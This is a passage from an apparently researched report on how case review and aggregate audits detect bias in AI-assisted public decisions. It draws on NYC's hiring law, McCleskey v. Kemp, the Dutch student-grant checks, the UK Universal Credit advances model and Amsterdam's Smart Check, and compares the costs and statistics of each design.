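Enforcement did not make up for these gaps. The New York State Comptroller reviewed DCWP's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called its enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the comptroller's test calls to the city's complaint line never reached DCWP. DCWP had checked the audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller found at least 17 potential problems in the same set.

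DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. In *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells bias audits, report that DCWP accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to look for violations before receiving complaints, or to investigate why it received so few complaints. That leaves the main weakness in place, because candidates who don't know that a tool scored them won't know to complain.

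As of mid-2025, Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under Local Law 144, but employers may face more pressure now. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that DCWP has a bigger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division, and that its commissioner, Sam Levine, has made algorithmic decisions one of his early priorities. In October, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported that his AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws. More inspectors could make employers publish the audits they owe, but a ratio based on the median score would be no more informative than before.

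### A disparity without a named victim

Even a perfectly measured disparity doesn't show that bias harmed a particular person. The US Supreme Court relied on this point in *McCleskey v. Kemp* in 1987. Warren McCleskey, a Black man, was on death row in Georgia for killing a white police officer. His lawyers presented a study of more than 2,000 murder cases by David Baldus and colleagues. After allowing for dozens of other factors, the odds of a death sentence were 4.3 times as high when the victim was white as when the victim was Black.

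The Court accepted for the sake of argument that the study was sound, but ruled against McCleskey by five votes to four. He had to prove that the people who decided his own case had acted with a discriminatory purpose, and statistics about other cases could not prove that. In dissent, Justice William Brennan calculated from the study that more than half of the defendants sentenced to death for killing white people would not have received that sentence if their victims had been Black. Applicants to the invented agency would have a weaker claim, since bias caused only 120 of the 920 refusals in group B, or 13%. The agency could truthfully tell each person refused that bias probably had nothing to do with their case, even though it did in those 120 cases.

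The Court did accept that statistics can support a claim about hiring or jury selection, which involve fewer people and fewer factors than death sentences across a whole state. An agency that applies one AI system and one set of criteria to everyone looks more like an employer than like Georgia's many separate juries. So the ruling is a weaker precedent against audits of AI-informed decisions than it first appears.

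The legal and computing scholar Reuben Binns makes a moral version of the objection in *Human Judgment in Algorithmic Loops*. He describes individual justice as judging each case on its own merits, without generalising from other people. An algorithm can only generalise, so if people are owed this kind of justice, a human has to provide it. Equal approval rates wouldn't satisfy an applicant whose unusual circumstances nobody had considered. Binns also recognises that letting officials respond to individual circumstances can make decisions less consistent, and so less fair between groups.

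Narayanan adds that bias audits have become a ritual, while explanations and appeals for individual decisions have made much less progress, partly because they need people and cost money. An agency that decided by tossing a coin would pass an audit of disparities, so such an audit doesn't test whether a system works.

The best answer to these objections is the legal scholar Jerry Mashaw's 1974 paper *The Management Side of Due Process*, which argued that hearings and appeals can't keep a mass benefits system accurate. Many people with good cases never appeal, and those who do are not typical. Nobody appeals against a wrongful approval. Winning an appeal does nothing for the next person with the same problem. Mashaw concluded that fair treatment requires agencies to sample their decisions, measure the errors and correct the causes, much as a factory controls the quality of its products.

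If a tenth of the people refused in group B appealed, and victims of bias appealed at the same rate as the others, only 12 of the 120 victims would get a second hearing.

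## Programmes where case review and audits examined the same decisions

Mashaw's argument implies that an agency could review every case and still treat one group badly for years. Several programmes allow a partial test, because officials or doctors dealt with people one at a time and analysts later compared groups across the same system.

### A health-care score that predicted spending

American hospitals and insurers offer extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments, to patients with complex health needs. Many use commercial risk scores to choose who gets this help. By industry estimates, tools of this kind cover about 200 million people in the United States each year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied one widely used score at a large academic hospital.

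Doctors reviewed only some of the results. The system automatically selected patients above the 97th percentile of risk. For patients between the 55th and 97th percentiles, it sent their primary care doctors some background information and a prompt to consider whether the patient would benefit. It sent no prompt for patients below the 55th percentile, so a seriously ill person with a low score might get no review.

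The hospital had recorded patients' race, which made an audit possible. Obermeyer and colleagues used the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015 to compare how ill the two groups were at the same score. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8. The researchers then simulated a fairer programme by swapping white patients just above the cut-off with Black patients just below it whenever the Black patient had more illnesses. They continued until the patients at the margin were equally ill, which raised Black patients' share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

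The bias arose because the score predicted health-care costs instead of illness. Black patients have less access to care, so the health system spends less on them than on equally ill white patients. A doctor reading one file could see the patient's diabetes and high blood pressure, but not that white patients with the same score were typically healthier. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* adds that clinicians may not have known that a low score could reflect undertreatment. Obermeyer and colleagues found that the doctors' decisions corrected only a small part of the bias.

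A careless audit that checked only how accurately the score predicted costs would have found little wrong and missed the disparity too. To compare patients' health, an analyst needed their medical records. The disparity in the 2013 records became public only in October 2019.

The researchers then worked with the score's developer on a version that predicted illness as well as cost. This version reduced the bias by 84%, measured by the extra illnesses Black patients had at the same score. The evidence comes from one algorithm at one hospital, but the researchers considered the algorithm typical of the industry. Any other score that treats spending as a measure of need could have the same fault.

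### Home visits to Dutch students

Dutch students who live away from their parents can get a larger grant. The agency that pays the grants, Dienst Uitvoering Onderwijs (DUO), sent inspectors to students' homes to catch those who only claimed to have moved out. From 2012 to 2023 it used a simple set of rules to help decide whom to check. The rules gave each student a score from 0 to 180, with more points for vocational students, younger students and those who lived near their parents. Human analysts then followed written instructions to choose students for investigation.

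The rules didn't mention ethnic origin, but students with a non-European migration background were more likely to have the characteristics that earned points. Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) report in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* that the unequal treatment went unnoticed for more than ten years and affected more than 350,000 students.

The visits could hardly have revealed it. An inspector had to find out whether a student lived at an address, and could answer that correctly every time without learning anything about how DUO had chosen the student. A manager who looked at the cases would also have seen respectable results, since DUO penalised nearly half of the students it visited (about 10,000 of roughly 22,000).

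Journalists and lawyers noticed the pattern first. In June 2023, Dutch news organisations reported that nearly all the accused students whom lawyers told them about had a migration background. This was good reason for suspicion but a weak measure, because students who hire a lawyer may differ from the others, and the figure didn't cover students DUO had left alone. DUO held no data on students' origins, so it asked the national statistics office for totals by country of birth and origin. The non-profit Algorithm Audit used these totals to confirm the disparity.

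Holstege and colleagues, several of whom work for Algorithm Audit, later tried to find the disparity without data on origin. They used software to sort 214,599 students from 2014 into clusters by education, age and distance from parents, and only afterwards estimated how many in each cluster had a non-European background.

| Cluster | Students | Rated high-risk | Non-European background (estimate) |
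|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly vocational students living near their parents | 35,042 | 50% | 41% |
| Mostly students in higher professional education | 123,203 | 19% | 17% |
| University students, typically living far from their parents | 56,354 | 3% | 10% |

If origin made no further difference within a cluster, these figures would mean that DUO rated about 28% of students with a non-European background high-risk, compared with 18% of the rest. But the clustering adds less than it seems to, because the software sorted students by the same three characteristics that DUO's rules used and was almost bound to find clusters with very different scores. Without the data on origin, it would have shown only that vocational students living near their parents got high scores, which was already clear from the rules.

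The researchers compared risk ratings rather than outcomes because they had outcomes for only 3,179 students whom DUO had reviewed manually. This is the selective labels problem, since nobody knew how many of the unvisited students were also claiming too much.

The government apologised in March 2024. That October, a court in Overijssel ruled against DUO in one student's case, and in November the government decided to reverse every penalty based on DUO's risk-based checks between 2012 and June 2023. In a letter on DUO's website, the minister explained that courts would probably disregard the evidence from the visits because DUO had selected the students in a discriminatory way. The government therefore reversed individual decisions, including correct ones, because of a finding about the whole group.

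Ministerie van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap's *Studiefinanciering* (2026), a letter from the education minister to parliament, accepts that the state is liable for damages. The government will offer €500 to students who were visited but not penalised, and €2,000 plus interest to those it penalised. It expects to spend €80 million, about half of it on administration, and to finish in 2030. The minister accepts that some money will go to students who really did live with their parents, so that no student has to prove that discrimination caused their particular visit, the kind of proof McCleskey couldn't give.

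Since June 2023, DUO has chosen students for visits at random. Ministerie van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap's *Stand van de Uitvoering* (June 2026) reported that DUO had begun the reversals and had successfully tested a milder check, which asks randomly chosen students to send proof such as a rental contract. DUO aims to introduce a new process during the 2026/27 academic year. It also wants a new risk model but doesn't have enough reliable data from past checks to validate one.

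### Universal Credit advances

People claiming Universal Credit, Britain's main benefit for people of working age, can ask for an advance before their first payment. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a machine learning model to look for fraud in these requests. UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning* dates the model's introduction to 2021–22. The model refers high-risk requests to an official, who approves or refuses them. The DWP calls this human decision the "ultimate safeguard".

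Some features of the human check should reduce automation bias. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a transparency record from December 2025, explains that officials see no risk score and don't know that the model referred a request. The DWP also sends them a random sample of low-risk requests, so they have less reason to assume that any given request is fraudulent. But, like other case reviewers, they can't tell whether the model refers too many people from one group.

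For some time, outsiders couldn't check the DWP's fairness analysis because it was unpublished. The DWP said in an annual report that the results did not "present any immediate concerns", as quoted in *DWP’s annual report leaves many questions about AI and automation unanswered* by the Public Law Project, a legal charity. The charity later used freedom of information law to obtain an analysis from February 2024. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that this analysis found statistically significant disparities for every characteristic it covered, including age, disability and nationality. Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee* reports that the DWP promised to publish its analysis of bias after criticism from a parliamentary committee.

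DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment, gives the results for April 2024 to March 2025. It reports two ratios for each group, both relative to a comparison group. The first compares how often the model referred the groups' requests. The second compares how often those referrals were "correct", meaning that an official refused the advance.

Neither ratio shows how often the model referred legitimate requests, but together they nearly do. If R is the referral ratio, C is the ratio of correct referrals and *p* is the share of the comparison group's referrals that were correct, then:

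$$\text{ratio of wrongful referrals} = R \times \frac{1 - Cp}{1 - p}$$

The DWP published ratios rather than the underlying rates, so the last two columns of the table try two values of *p*.

| Group (compared with) | Referrals | Correct referrals | Wrongful referrals if *p* = 10% | Wrongful referrals if *p* = 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 (35–44) | 1.67 | 1.21 | 1.63 | 1.44 |
| Aged 45–54 (35–44) | 1.35 | 0.86 | 1.37 | 1.48 |
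| Aged 55–65 (35–44) | 2.80 | 0.58 | 2.93 | 3.58 |
| Non-UK nationals (UK nationals) | 2.27 | 0.97 | 2.28 | 2.32 |
| Couples (single claimants) | 0.83 | 0.24 | 0.90 | 1.25 |
| Reported an illness (did not) | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.39 | 0.48 |

Whatever *p* is, the model wrongly referred non-UK nationals at least 2.2 times as often as UK nationals, and people aged 55 to 65 at least 2.8 times as often as those aged 35 to 44. The ratio was even higher for people aged 66 and over, at 49 for all referrals, but they made up only 0.1% of the data.

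The DWP instead counts it as a sign that the model works well if both ratios are above 1 or both are below 1. It therefore called the result for couples "good", although their referrals were only a quarter as likely to be correct as those of single claimants. If more than about 21% of single claimants' referrals were correct, the model wrongly referred couples more often than single people. The DWP's rule is hard to justify, because a model that referred every request above the same level of risk would refer more people from a riskier group, but there is no reason why those referrals should also be correct more often.

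More seriously, the analysis treats the officials' decisions as correct. If officials were too ready to refuse non-UK nationals, the model's referrals of non-UK nationals would look more accurate than they were. The DWP relies on officials to correct the model and also uses their decisions to judge it, so its figures can't show whether the officials are biased.

The analysis also covered only one of the characteristics that British equality law protects, age, because too few of the people the model referred had answered the DWP's equality questions. It had no results for race or disability, although it did compare people who had reported an illness with those who hadn't.

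A wrongful referral usually did limited harm, since the median delay was one day when officials approved a request that the model had referred. The DWP concluded that there was minimal concern about discrimination, but promised to retrain the model to reduce the disparities by age and nationality. In its December 2025 record, the department still relied on the July assessment.

IMA's *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) reported in August 2026 that another inquiry had ended with no further action. The IMA, the public body that protects the rights of European citizens who lived in the UK before Brexit, had looked into concerns about nationality in the processing of advances and contacted the DWP.

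### Measuring caseworkers and a model in Amsterdam

None of these analyses directly compared the AI's bias with that of the people it assisted or replaced. Amsterdam made that comparison when it developed Smart Check, a model that picked out welfare applications for investigation. The city wanted to carry out fewer investigations, find real problems in a larger share of them, and treat vulnerable groups fairly. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes the project. The city gave the journalists its code and, because privacy law prevented it from sharing its data, ran their tests on the data itself.

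The model used 15 pieces of information, not including gender or nationality. Before relying on it, the city tested it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts reinvestigated the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The test was in effect an audit based on second judgements of individual cases, and neither the audit nor the case reviews would have worked alone.

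The results depended on the measure, as these figures for the original model show.

| Measure | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 53% | 35% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 17.7% | 13.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those with nothing to investigate | 44% | 26% |
| Flags that were wrong | 33% | 40% |

The model disadvantaged non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures and Dutch applicants by the last. Both can be true because 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in these data counted as worth investigating, compared with 47% of the Dutch applicants. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

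By that measure, the caseworkers were biased too, but in a different direction. They wrongly investigated women more often than men, and people with a non-Dutch nationality apparently less often than people with only Dutch nationality. So replacing the caseworkers with the original model would have moved the burden from one group to another, which an audit of the model alone would not have revealed.

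The city corrected the model by changing how much weight each past case had in its training. The gap between people with Western and non-Western nationalities almost disappeared, but the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew.

In mid-2023 the city tested the corrected model on live applications. According to *Researchworthiness*, the Municipality of Amsterdam's public register entry, three different employees checked each flagged application. The first decided whether it was really worth investigating, the second investigated it and the third made the final decision.

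The model now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. It also led to more investigations but wasn't much more reliable than the old process at finding problems. The three human checks came after the flag, so they couldn't prevent the biased flagging. Lighthouse Reports couldn't fully explain why the bias had reversed. Chance may have contributed, since the trial lasted only about three months.

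The city announced in November 2023 that it was shelving the project. The model had completely replaced the caseworkers' screening during the trial, so nobody could check whether caseworkers would have done better on the same applications. Leaving a random share of applications to the caseworkers would have solved that problem. The register lists Smart Check as out of use since September 2023. Yet the entry, last changed in September 2025, still states that the model treats groups more equally than the old process and judges applications better than staff. The live trial did not support these claims.

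### Who noticed first

Amsterdam had planned to check its model for bias, so it found the bias before the model affected anyone. Elsewhere, outsiders usually gave the first warning. Rotterdam scored welfare recipients for fraud risk from 2017 to 2021. *Rotterdam Risk Score* reports that journalists at Lighthouse Reports and *WIRED* obtained the code and data and found that the model appeared to discriminate by gender and by language skill, which can be a proxy for ethnicity. The city told Lighthouse Reports that it had never tested whether the model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately. France's family benefits agency, CNAF, also confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias.

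The agencies' failure to run audits was a bigger problem in these cases than any flaw in auditing itself. The journalists in Rotterdam found the problem with a comparison the city could have made years earlier, and academics did the same for the racial gap in US tax audits. In the Dutch student case, the lawyers' clients provided the first clue and statistics confirmed it. Complaints and individual cases can show an analyst where to look, particularly when an agency doesn't record who belongs to the relevant groups.

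A careful reader might also have caught some of these problems without any outcome data. Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes argue in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* that people could have identified the biases in Rotterdam's model beforehand by examining the categories it used and the history of the Dutch welfare system. DUO's rules would have been even easier to check this way, since they had only three factors. But such a reading can only raise a suspicion, not show how large a disparity is, and it's much harder with a model that combines hundreds of variables.

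Evidence from child protection, by contrast, is more favourable to human review. *Better Together?* (2025) reports a field experiment in which workers decided which reports to investigate, some with an algorithm's help. Workers who had the algorithm produced smaller disparities by race, ethnicity, gender and socioeconomic status than workers without it. The researchers also estimated that the algorithm alone would have produced larger disparities than the workers who used it. For differences in children's health, the workers' advantage over the algorithm alone was not statistically significant. The result agrees with the earlier findings from Allegheny County.

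### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have given the same biased decisions to single reviewers, panels and auditors and compared what each found. The closest are the experiments on the layout of pay figures, which involved no panels or statistical tests. In one, *Organization of Information and the Detection of Gender Discrimination*, people also judged underpayment more unfair when it affected women than when it affected men, so the layout wasn't the only influence on what they perceived.

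The order in which people see the evidence may also matter. In 1965 the psychologists Ward and Jenkins found that people were much better at judging whether two events were related when they saw a summary table than when they saw the cases one at a time. But the table helped less if people had already gone through the cases. If the same is true of discrimination, officials who have handled hundreds of files may be slow to believe an audit that contradicts their experience.

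*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) compares ways of choosing which hiring decisions a person should review. Its method ranks decisions by the estimated effect of bias on each one. The top 5% of decisions included 55% of the candidates harmed by bias, compared with 6% when the same number of decisions was chosen at random or by group membership. If the method worked as well at the invented agency, a reviewer who read the 500 top-ranked files out of 10,000 would see 66 of the 120 people wrongly refused, instead of about 7.

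However, this comparison measures only how many harmed candidates' files each queue sends to a reviewer. It counts those candidates as found even if the reviewer would not recognise the harm. At the 75% hit rate from the pay-rise experiment, the agency's reviewer would overturn about 50 of the 66 decisions.

The real programmes can't replace a direct comparison. At DUO, a disparity lasted for years even though people handled every case, but these programmes can't show how often that happens, because a programme in which caseworkers spot a bias early and fix it rarely attracts journalists or researchers. Unlike the caseworkers, the auditors usually had data on group membership, and in the DUO case they already knew from the press what to look for. An inspector with the same data might have seen the disparity just as quickly.

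These programmes provide almost no evidence about panels. In Amsterdam, three employees handled each flagged application, but they did different jobs one after another and didn't judge the same question independently. We therefore can't tell from these programmes whether several independent judgements of each case would have exposed the bias sooner.

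## Costs, remedies and combined designs

The three designs would also cost the invented agency very different amounts. Suppose reading a file and judging the result takes 20 minutes, an hour of staff time costs $40 including overheads, and an analyst needs about a month (150 hours) to audit a year's decisions.

| Design | Files read | Hours a year | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer for every decision | 10,000 | 3,333 | $133,000 |
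| Three reviewers for every decision | 10,000, three times each | 10,000 | $400,000 |
| One reviewer for every refusal | 4,120 | 1,373 | $55,000 |
| Three reviewers for every refusal | 4,120, three times each | 4,120 | $165,000 |
| Second look at a random 5% | 500 | 167 | $6,700 |
| Aggregate audit | None | 150 | $6,000 |

Reviewing every decision would take about two full-time staff, or about six with a panel of three. The agency could save more than half of this staff time by reviewing only refusals, but reviewers would never see a wrongful approval.

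The audit takes little time because the analyst uses records the agency already keeps, and that time hardly depends on the number of decisions. An agency with 100,000 decisions a year would need 33,000 hours to review them all, but perhaps still only a month for the audit. An office with fewer than about 450 decisions could reread every file in the time an audit takes, and would have too few decisions for an audit to detect a modest gap.

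### Real prices

Published prices for bias audits vary widely. *How much does a NYC bias audit cost?* (Langley, 2026) puts the starting price for auditing one tool under New York City's law at around $1,500 to $2,000, and says large firms often charge tens of thousands of dollars for complex work. Langley's firm sells these audits and charges $1,950 for one tool. Pymetrics paid Northeastern University $104,465 for its 2020 audit, which would pay for about 2,600 hours of case review at the invented agency.

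Even the expensive audit described in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (2021), by Christo Wilson and colleagues, left a lot out. The team checked whether the company's software correctly tested new models against the four-fifths rule, and tried but failed to get a biased model past those tests. By agreement, they did not question the choice of rule or look at combinations of race and sex. They also did not audit the company's yearly checks on models already in use.

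*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), a later study, analysed the results of nearly 4.2 million real applications that went through Pymetrics and found adverse impact against Black applicants in 10.6% of positions. About a quarter of Black applicants' applications went to models with this problem. The two findings are compatible, because a model can pass a test before release and still produce a disparity among the people who later apply. An agency that pays for an audit should therefore make sure it covers final decisions about real applicants.

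Pymetrics also had an inexpensive way of using a second reviewer. Before it released a model, one data scientist completed a checklist of more than 100 questions, and another reviewed both the checklist and the model. This check is done once per model, so its cost is the same whether the model scores a hundred people or a million. It can't catch mistakes that officials make later.

The assumed 20 minutes a file may be far too short when the reviewer has to establish the correct answer. American states have long done such reviews through the Benefit Accuracy Measurement programme. Trained investigators reconstruct samples of paid and denied claims for unemployment benefits, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *UI Benefit Accuracy Measurement Fact Sheet*. In the pilot for denied claims, five states each investigated about 600 denials. When the state had denied a claim because of the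 person's earnings record, the department says, investigators went through the agency's records, interviewed the claimant and contacted former employers.

The U.S. Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Benefit Accuracy Measurement Operations Guide* (2013) estimated that each investigation took 9.11 hours. At that rate, the invented agency's 5% sample would take about 4,600 hours, which is more than one person would need to spend 20 minutes reading each of the 10,000 files.

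### Delay and missing group data

Case review makes applicants wait, though perhaps only for a day or so, as with Universal Credit advances. Three reviewers need not take longer than one if they work at the same time.

An audit does not delay decisions, but the bias continues while the data build up. The agency wrongly refuses 10 people a month, so it would harm about 40 before an audit had an 80% chance of detecting the gap. An outside audit adds time. The Northeastern contract allowed four months for the work and up to another 60 days for the final report. Pymetrics then had 30 days to start fixing any problems before the team published negative findings. Re-review can also be slow. The U.S. Department of Labor set states a target of completing reviews of 85% of sampled denials within 90 days.

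If the agency added a one-minute question about group membership to its form, applicants would spend a total of 167 hours a year answering it, as much time as staff spend on the 5% sample. Some applicants would decline to answer. If 30% did so for reasons unrelated to the outcome, the agency would need about six months of decisions instead of four.

Software can't remove this burden. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, describe a tool their company built for New York's audits. They still list data requirements and data reliability among the main difficulties.

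### A 5% re-review sample

A **re-review sample** is a random set of decided cases that someone judges again to estimate how often decisions are wrong. The agency's sample of 500 decisions would contain about 6 of the 120 people wrongly refused. A reviewer with the hit and false-alarm rates from the pay-rise experiment would flag about 85 of the 500 decisions, including 4 or 5 of the 6 wrongful refusals.

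As a way of finding victims, this is almost useless. It isn't much better as a way of measuring errors, at least with reviewers like these. Taken at face value, the flags suggest that 17% of decisions are wrong, when the true figure is 1.2%. An analyst who knows the reviewers' hit rate *H* and false-alarm rate *F* can correct for this:

$$\text{estimated error rate} = \frac{\text{share flagged} - F}{H - F} = \frac{0.167 - 0.16}{0.75 - 0.16} \approx 1.2\%$$

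The correction is right on average, but with 500 files the margin of error is about 5.5 percentage points either way, so the agency couldn't tell whether it had made no mistakes or hundreds.

Suppose that investigators as thorough as the American ones get every answer right. They would find the 6 wrongful refusals, all in group B. If mistakes were equally likely for every qualified applicant, all six would come from group B only about once in 16,000 samples. The same 500 files that were nearly useless with quick reviewers would therefore provide strong evidence of bias. The result would be less clear if ordinary mistakes also affected both groups.

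Careful investigations are expensive, so the choice of files matters. According to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Supporting Statement Part B*, states draw separate weekly samples for three kinds of denial. The agency could similarly draw 100 refusals from each group. On average, it would find 13 wrongful refusals in group B and none in group A, with less than half as many files. To estimate the total number of wrongful refusals, the analyst would scale each group's result up to its full number of refusals. The agency would also need a smaller sample of approvals to find wrongful ones.

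These answers would also provide the error rates that the audit otherwise lacks. The investigators should not see the AI's recommendation or the official's decision, since either could influence their answers. Britain's fairness analysis of Universal Credit advances lacked this independence because it treated officials' decisions as correct.

A poorly run sample can waste skilled reviewers' scarce time. Medical Xpress' *New research finds flaws in veterans' claims system* (2019) reports that the US Board of Veterans' Appeals had raised its output to 85,000 cases a year. A 5–10% sample would require rereading 4,250 to 8,500 drafts a year. The review office's former head complained that the Board's most talented attorneys could have been working to reduce errors instead.

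### Finding the people affected

An audit can show that the agency refuses too many people in group B, and reviewers can then look for the individuals affected. This makes case review more efficient, because reviewers no longer have to search everyone's refusals. The table uses the earlier hit and false-alarm rates.

| Refusals reopened | Hours | Wrongful refusals overturned | Sound refusals overturned |
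|---|---|---|---|
| All 4,120, one reviewer | 1,373 | 90 | 640 |
| 920 in group B, one reviewer | 307 | 90 | 128 |
| 920 in group B, majority of three | 920 | 101 | 56 |

A single reviewer who checks only group B's refusals finds as many victims as one who checks all the refusals, in less than a quarter of the time and with far fewer mistaken approvals. But 30 of the 120 victims still get nothing.

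Reopening files by group can also be unfair. If ordinary mistakes had led the agency to refuse 5% of qualified people in group A, another 240 wrongly refused people would get no second look. If the audit can find what caused the wrong refusals, it is better to reopen files by cause. For example, if the AI marks down certain postcodes, the agency can reopen every refusal from those postcodes, whatever the applicant's group.

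The agency could also compensate everyone it refused in group B, without trying to identify the victims. At $500 each, this would cost $460,000, of which $400,000 would go to people it had refused correctly. Reading all 920 files would cost about $12,000. The Dutch government chose broad compensation after its risk-based home visits to students, but in that case discrimination had tainted the evidence itself. An agency whose files are still reliable has a much stronger reason to review them individually.

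Whichever remedy it chooses, the agency also has to correct the process. Otherwise it will reopen a similar set of files next year.

### Matched test files

A matched test provides the comparison that a single case lacks. The agency writes pairs of application files that are identical except for a name or address, which is associated with group A in one file and group B in the other. It then sends the two files to different, randomly chosen officials as if they were ordinary applications. Kim notes in *Auditing Algorithms* that social scientists have long used field experiments to test for discrimination in employment and consumer transactions.

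Because both applicants in a pair are equally qualified, the test needs far fewer decisions than an audit of approval rates. Suppose every test applicant deserves approval, but the agency refuses 5% of qualified people in group A through slips and 15% in group B through slips and bias. Only pairs with different results count as evidence. The agency will refuse only the group B applicant in 14.25% of pairs (*b*) and only the group A applicant in 4.25% (*c*). The number of pairs that gives an 80% chance of detecting the bias is:

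$$n = \frac{\left[1.96\sqrt{b+c} + 0.84\sqrt{b+c-(b-c)^2}\right]^2}{(b-c)^2} \approx 143$$

That makes 286 files, which would take officials about 95 hours. An audit of approval rates needs about 3,360 real decisions to have the same chance of detecting the agency's gap.

The agency can also test the AI and the officials separately. Running both versions of a file through the AI costs almost nothing, so an analyst can test thousands of pairs. If officials then see the same AI recommendation for both versions, any consistent difference in their decisions comes from them.

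The test covers only the signals someone thought to vary. A matched pair of written files, for example, would not reveal how officials react to accents in interviews. Officials may also treat a file differently if they realise it's a test. The result also depends on which applicants the agency invents, because bias may affect borderline cases much more than obviously strong ones. So although a matched test can show that the agency treats applicants unfairly because of a signal, it is a poor guide to how many real applicants this has harmed.

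### Choosing which files people read

If staff can read only 500 files, the way the agency chooses them matters more than small differences in the reviewers' skill.

| How the agency chooses 500 files | Wrongly refused people among them |
|---|---|
| At random from all decisions | 6 |
| At random from all refusals | 15 |
| At random from group B's decisions | 30 |
| At random from group B's refusals | 65 |
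| By the ranking in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* | 66, if it worked as well as in the study |

Once an audit has identified the group and the kind of decision, picking matching files at random works about as well as the sophisticated ranking. The study's 55% looked impressive partly because its main comparison found only 6%. That comparison selected people for review by group membership and apparently ignored whether the model had rejected them.

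A more basic problem is that Jay Barach's *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* used no hiring decisions. Barach trained a simple model on US census records to predict who earned more than $50,000, and treated a prediction of high income as success in a job application. The model took sex, race and age group as inputs. To measure bias in a decision, Barach changed those details to the favoured group's and ran the model again. A person counted as harmed if the model rejected them the first time and accepted them the second. This applied to 0.9% of the 14,653 people in the test data, or about 130.

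Anyone who can run this calculation already has a complete list of the people it counts as harmed, so a reviewer could find all of them by reading only their files, which make up less than 1% of the decisions. The study instead ranked decisions by how much the score changed in either direction. The top 1% of files in that ranking included half of the harmed people, but finding four-fifths of them required reading the top 34%. The 55% therefore measures how well one result of the calculation predicts another, not how well the method finds people whom a real employer treated unfairly.

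Automatic correction can also do harm. Group membership changed 8% of all decisions, usually in the candidate's favor. When Barach reversed all of these changes, women's success rate rose from 8% to 45% of men's, but more than half of the people the model had originally accepted were rejected.

Rerunning the model is still a good idea when an agency knows which input to change. If the AI marks down applicants from a certain postcode, the agency can score the refused applicants again with a neutral postcode and reopen the cases in which the recommendation changes. In the best case, this would identify all 120 victims. It would miss them if nobody suspected the postcode, or if the officials introduced the bias. It also wouldn't have exposed the fault in the American health-care score, which predicted spending instead of illness.

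Many organisations send a case to a person only when the AI's confidence is low. *Beyond accuracy* (Yorke, 2026) shows that the share of cases sent can vary widely with how the model is set up. Eight set-ups of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, sorted 1,200 questions to the British prime minister into 21 topics. The set-ups differed in, for example, whether the prompt included examples or asked the model to reason first. Their accuracy, measured against human coders, was almost the same, at 68% to 70%. But a rule that flagged every answer with a confidence score below 0.99 sent between 0.9% and 41% of answers to a reviewer, depending on the set-up.

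At the invented agency, that would be the difference between 90 files a year (30 hours of work) and 4,100 (nearly 1,400 hours). With the default set-up, the rule did some good. It flagged 36% of answers, and the rest were 84% accurate. With the set-up that flagged almost nothing, the unflagged answers were no more accurate than usual. One possible reason is that, when the model reasoned first, the software read the score before the final answer. Yorke did not study decisions about individuals or observe any reviewers, so the exact percentages won't carry over to an agency. The flagging rule should be tested again whenever the set-up changes.

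Confidence is also a doubtful guide to bias. On 191 questions, all eight set-ups agreed with each other but not with the human coders. An AI that has learned to mark down group B may do so just as consistently, and with high confidence. An agency that uses confidence scores should therefore also review a random sample of the cases the AI was sure about. Yorke suggests that organisations also record the version and set-up they tested, the cases they left out, the rule for sending cases to review and who is responsible for it.

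### Checking the people who check

Reviewers and auditors can fail too, and Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, proposes designing oversight on that assumption. He distinguishes first-degree overseers, who can influence a decision before anyone makes it, from second-degree overseers, who can only correct it afterwards. The agency's officials belong to the first kind, and its auditors and appeal panels to the second. Either may lack competence or have bad incentives. He takes six principles from democratic theory, which an agency might apply like this:

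| Principle | What the agency could do |
|---|---|
| Justification | Show by testing that its reviewers improve decisions |
| Periodical mandates | Change its auditor every few years |
| Collective decisions | Have several people judge the same case |
| Limited competence of institutions | Let a second, equally expert body check the auditor |
| Justiciability and accountability | Allow appeals and make careless overseers liable |
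| Transparency | Publish its test results in language the public can follow |

The principles can conflict, since a new auditor has less reason to please the agency but also less experience with its systems. Laux expects the principles to improve incentives more reliably than competence, which seems right. The principles address the bad incentives that undermined review at the Board of Veterans' Appeals. The study of that programme, quoted in SIEPR's *New research finds flaws in veterans' claims system*, gives a "sobering picture" of agencies' ability to develop such checks internally. Better incentives would not, however, help a reviewer detect bias when the file contains no sign of it.

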